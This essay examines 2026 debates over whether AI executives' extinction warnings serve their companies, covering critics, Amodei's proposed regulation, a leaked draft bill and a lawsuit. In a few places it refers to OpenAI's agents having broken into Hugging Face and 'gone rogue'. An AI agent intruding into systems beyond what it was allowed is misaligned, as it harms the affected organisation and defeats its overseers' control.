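On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

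Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On September 12 he published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

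Critics were already answering that AI's real dangers lay elsewhere. Marcus replied to Coxon on September 10, and Lennard's article in The Intercept appeared days after Amodei's essay.

### What the critics repeated and what they added

Some of these replies resembled arguments made in 2023. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), published in the British weekly The New World, the science writer Philip Ball listed fraud, deepfakes and breaches of artists' copyright among AI's real problems. He also objected to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", arguing that the phrase diverts blame from the company. Gebru and her co-authors had said much the same about the pause letter.

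Ball's complaint about interviewers was more original. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill everyone, he pointed to the break-in, an answer that required no inside knowledge. Ball also noticed that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. Reporters should ask such questions, and ask them equally of people who call the risk negligible. Marcus pointed out that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of his forecasts went beyond his expertise.

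Data centers, schools and war had all become more prominent since 2023. Mittelstadt and Wachter had mentioned data centers' use of water in 2023, and by September 2026 Lennard could point to growing opposition to the centers. Branko Marcetic wrote about schools and war in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He cited MIT researchers who describe a "cognitive surrender" among students, and he also cited a figure that 95% of students use AI with their assignments. That figure could include students who only check their grammar, so it doesn't show how many have stopped thinking for themselves. Eisikovits had raised the same worry earlier with less evidence.

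Richards and colleagues had listed military misuse of AI among the neglected dangers in 2023, but Marcetic could cite actual cases. He pointed to a Bloomberg report on the US strike that killed scores of schoolgirls in Iran. By his account, military staff had used Maven, an AI tool from Palantir, to cut the time spent choosing targets from hours to a few minutes, and had assumed that it would catch errors in the intelligence.

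He also retold a CNN report from that month. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons program among the cargo. US forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

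That is one person's judgment, and boarding a ship need not lead to war. But the story fits poorly with the usual contrast between real harms and imagined catastrophes. The chatbot made an ordinary error, an analyst trusted it, and Marcetic himself feared that this could have led to nuclear war. This is close to the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. The error was also repaired, because somebody checked the report in time. Marcetic called the debate over extinction mostly beside the point, but he did not dismiss the danger of superintelligence. Two weeks earlier, his magazine had published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which calls AI's risks existential and proposes challenging the industry's concentrated power.

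Writers on the political right were making the argument before these events. In June the conservative site HotAir posted *AI Doomsday Warnings Distract from More Imminent AI Concerns* (Welborn, 2026), an excerpt from a piece by Daniel Nuccio of the Brownstone Institute. Opponents of COVID-19 restrictions founded the think tank in 2021. Nuccio complained that people who tell the public to fear AI often don't say what the danger is, or even what they mean by "AI", and he joked about programs that "go full Skynet".

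After the calls for a slowdown, HotAir's David Strom made a more partisan version of the argument. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) called Skynet the "cinematic" danger, one that is easy to sell and useful for frightening people into accepting an industry cartel. His first example of a real danger was totalitarian control of information, which he expected Democrats to exercise through AI companies. Marcetic and Strom agree that talk of extinction hides the real dangers but disagree about what those dangers are, so a reader can accept the distraction claim without learning which present harm deserves attention.

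### What a company could gain by warning people

The motive claim can be true even if nobody is lying. A company may let its staff's sincere fears circulate because they are useful, just as a newspaper may print a columnist's honest opinions because they sell copies. Ball and Richard Seymour, another writer in Jacobin, both accept that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, however, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

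The first possible gain is that the warnings make the product look more impressive, as Luccioni and LaCroix argued. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour borrowed the word "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour thought the warnings also help people justify continuing to build AI, since those who consider themselves careful can say that somebody worse will build it if they don't. On that reasoning, a greater danger is a stronger reason to stay ahead. However, Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so it matters what evidence would convince him of that.

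Large AI companies could also gain from regulation. A hypothetical rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argued that big companies did not need to capture these regulations because they had originated them.

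The warnings also make insiders the authorities, because if only the people who build AI understand how dangerous it is, governments have to ask them what to do. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) had complained in February that such warnings cast AI's builders as both heroes and Cassandras. Ball developed the point in October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the magazine Prospect. He argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose machines nobody else can understand, and that politicians and journalists had few resources for challenging it.

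Ball thought the real answer to the warnings was to criticize this framing, not to argue about "the numbers or probabilities". But the right policy depends heavily on whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million, and criticizing the framing doesn't help a government work out which it is. Ball's own account of the story's history also counts against the idea that the industry imposed it, since he names Bostrom and Hawking among the people who told it earlier, and neither was selling AI.

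### From "they benefit" to "it is false"

A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. The company's interest is a reason to give its warnings less weight, or at most to ignore them. Suppose, with invented figures, that you think there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown. If AI companies were three times as likely to issue warnings when the danger was real as when it was not, hearing one should raise your estimate to about 14%. If they were equally likely to issue warnings in either case, your estimate should stay at 5%.

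The most extreme version of the motive claim therefore makes a company's warning worthless as evidence. The warning would be evidence of safety, and lower your estimate below 5%, only if companies were more likely to warn people when there was no danger than when there was. Self-interest alone gives no reason to expect that.

Seymour argued separately that the danger is unreal. He wrote that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that when researchers speak of its "goals" they are describing regular behavior, which can't cause anything or generate further goals. This is the probability claim, and it needs an answer whatever the AI companies' motives are. Regular behavior can be enough to cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had internal goals, and a better word for what drove them would not have helped the people who had to deal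 with the results.

### Three predictions

The claim that executives' warnings are self-interested can be tested against their behavior. If it were true, they would propose rules that hurt competitors more than their own companies, ask for less in private than in public, and expect their warnings to attract investors.

The evidence on investment is hard to interpret. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two quarters running, was preparing to go public, and boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Alarm and fundraising can clearly go together, but investors had an obvious reason to buy shares in a profitable,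 fast-growing company even without the warnings. Measuring what the warnings contributed would require comparing the money that followed them with the money that followed new products.

Anthropic made some sacrifices. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It had also begun waiting 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making later models more capable. These steps delayed the company, but much less than Amodei's proposed law would, since it might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He could answer that if one company waited that long alone, it would fall behind less careful rivals. That is a good reason to want a law, but it also means that Anthropic's voluntary steps are weak evidence of how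 much it would give up.

**Amodei's plan** appeared on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that a law on the most capable models should include five elements:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new model or use one internally;
- mandatory tests by the government or organizations it licenses, with power to block training, internal use or release;
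- outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI, such as the waiting period;
- limits on how quickly the whole industry's models improve.

The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

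Sacks is right about fixed costs in general, but his objection depends on which companies the law would cover. Amodei was writing about frontier models, and a revenue threshold like SB 53's would exempt nearly every start-up. Safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and alter, so lawmakers might later extend the rules to them, which would make Sacks's objection much stronger. The speed limits are harder to explain as an attack on small competitors, because they would restrict the leading companies and give everyone else time to catch up.

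The charge of self-interest is stronger against Amodei's proposals on China. He called for tighter controls on chip exports, for keeping Chinese companies out of American data centers, and for a crackdown on *distillation*, the practice of training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Each measure could make the world safer if he is right about authoritarian states, and each would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. He also considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". VandeHei and Allen reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop training more powerful models altogether.

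**The leaked bill** is the best evidence on lobbying. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The table compares the draft with Amodei's later essay, using the summary of the draft in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | **Draft bill leaked in October** | **Amodei's essay in November** |
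|---|---|---|
| **When the government may block a model** | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| **Who tests** | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Government agencies or organizations they license |
| **Pace of development** | No limit | Waiting period and an industry-wide limit |

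The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had drafted it at lawmakers' request to show how its existing proposals might look in a bill, and that the ideas about pace were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

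The leak supports a modest version of the claim about motives, that commercial interests can weaken the rules a company asks for even if its fears are sincere. It fits less well with Sacks's version, because he accused Anthropic of wanting rules so burdensome that only the largest companies could comply, while Hashim accused it of wanting rules too weak to stop a dangerous model. They could both be right about a law that required expensive paperwork and rarely stopped anything, which is the outcome to watch for. The people who caught the problem were mostly safety advocates, who wanted Anthropic to act on its own warnings.

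So far the companies have gained little from the warnings. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI's leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". But the warnings could still have been a strategy, even if it has failed so far, and Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January, have promised to make AI legislation a priority.

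### When a warning becomes evidence in court

On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reported that the nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

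The suit shows that public warnings can hurt a company as well as help it. An executive who says in public that a product might kill everybody makes it hard to argue later that nobody could have known. The suit doesn't show that the executives were sincere, since they may have underestimated the legal risk, or that they were right. But any account of the warnings as a sales pitch has to weigh the harm to the company against the benefit.

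The suit also shows that distrusting the companies implies little about which policy to support. Karpf wanted regulators who could punish them, as bank regulators can. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also favored regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested in September that companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them. All three distrusted the companies' motives but disagreed about what to do because they had different views of government and of the danger, and evidence about Amodei's sincerity would not settle either disagreement.

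### Warnings without a product and reassurance with one

The charge of self-interest explains executives' warnings better than those of people who have nothing to sell. Hinton, no longer at Google, told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of extinction was not unreasonable, and that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. Coxon gave up his job. Bostrom and Russell were warning about superintelligence before any company sold a chatbot, and Public Citizen is trying to stop the products. None of them is completely disinterested, since authors want readers and campaign groups want donors, but a plan to raise Anthropic's share price doesn't explain what they say.

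Self-interest only partly explains Amodei's views, since he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he founded Anthropic. But his employers already had an interest in AI, and a long-held belief can become more convenient as the person who holds it gets richer. Ball is right that experience in the industry doesn't make someone an expert on the fate of civilization. He also thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable, which is true where their interests bias them but not where they have seen unreleased systems.

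The same suspicion applies to reassurance. Investors in AI start-ups stand to gain if governments decide that the danger is imaginary and leave the industry alone. Sacks and Andreessen have both made their careers as such investors, and Andreessen's firm told the House of Lords that existential worries were a distraction. Quartz argued that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse can both justify pouring money into AI laboratories or exempting them from oversight, whereas a technology that takes decades to pay off justifies neither. But the developers of a "normal" technology would also welcome the conclusion that it needs no special rules. Anyone who rejects Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount Andreessen's reassurances for the same reason, and judge the danger by the evidence about AI itself.

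### What a skeptic should now concede

In November, the philosopher Dan Williams considered that evidence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He set out three beliefs that many people in AI safety share: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams is broadly skeptical of all three, but he pointed out that each combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale, and that the best arguments against these beliefs deal only with speed and scale.

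He thinks a responsible skeptic has to stop calling AI systems stochastic parrots and predicting that progress is about to hit a wall. One measure of progress is the length of software task that the best systems can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, and the faster rate makes it 8 to 16 times longer each year. Anyone who claims that AI is barely improving has to explain these figures, even though success half the time is not enough for most jobs and software is unusually easy for AI systems to practice on.

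Enthusiasts have also recently predicted what AI can do better than many of their critics have. The subheading of Ball's article in The New World called most predictions by people in AI wrong. But Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. He also thinks Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the next five years has held up surprisingly well. These are a few well-known cases, not a full count, and the industry has made bad predictions too, especially about self-driving cars.

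A skeptic can still doubt that the change will be sudden. Extreme events are rare, and predicting the fastest transformation in history requires unusually strong evidence. Williams accepts that self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. This leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about diffusion largely intact. The case for dealing with wartime errors and students' loss of skills doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

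But Williams finds none of the skeptical arguments conclusive, so he thinks skeptics must allow that the enthusiasts might be right and that governments should give this possibility considerable weight. A skeptic who accepts Williams's point about direction can't set superintelligence aside, as Etzioni did in 2016, by placing it beyond the foreseeable horizon. Expecting superintelligence in 2050 instead of 2028 justifies slower and cheaper preparations, but it doesn't justify making none.
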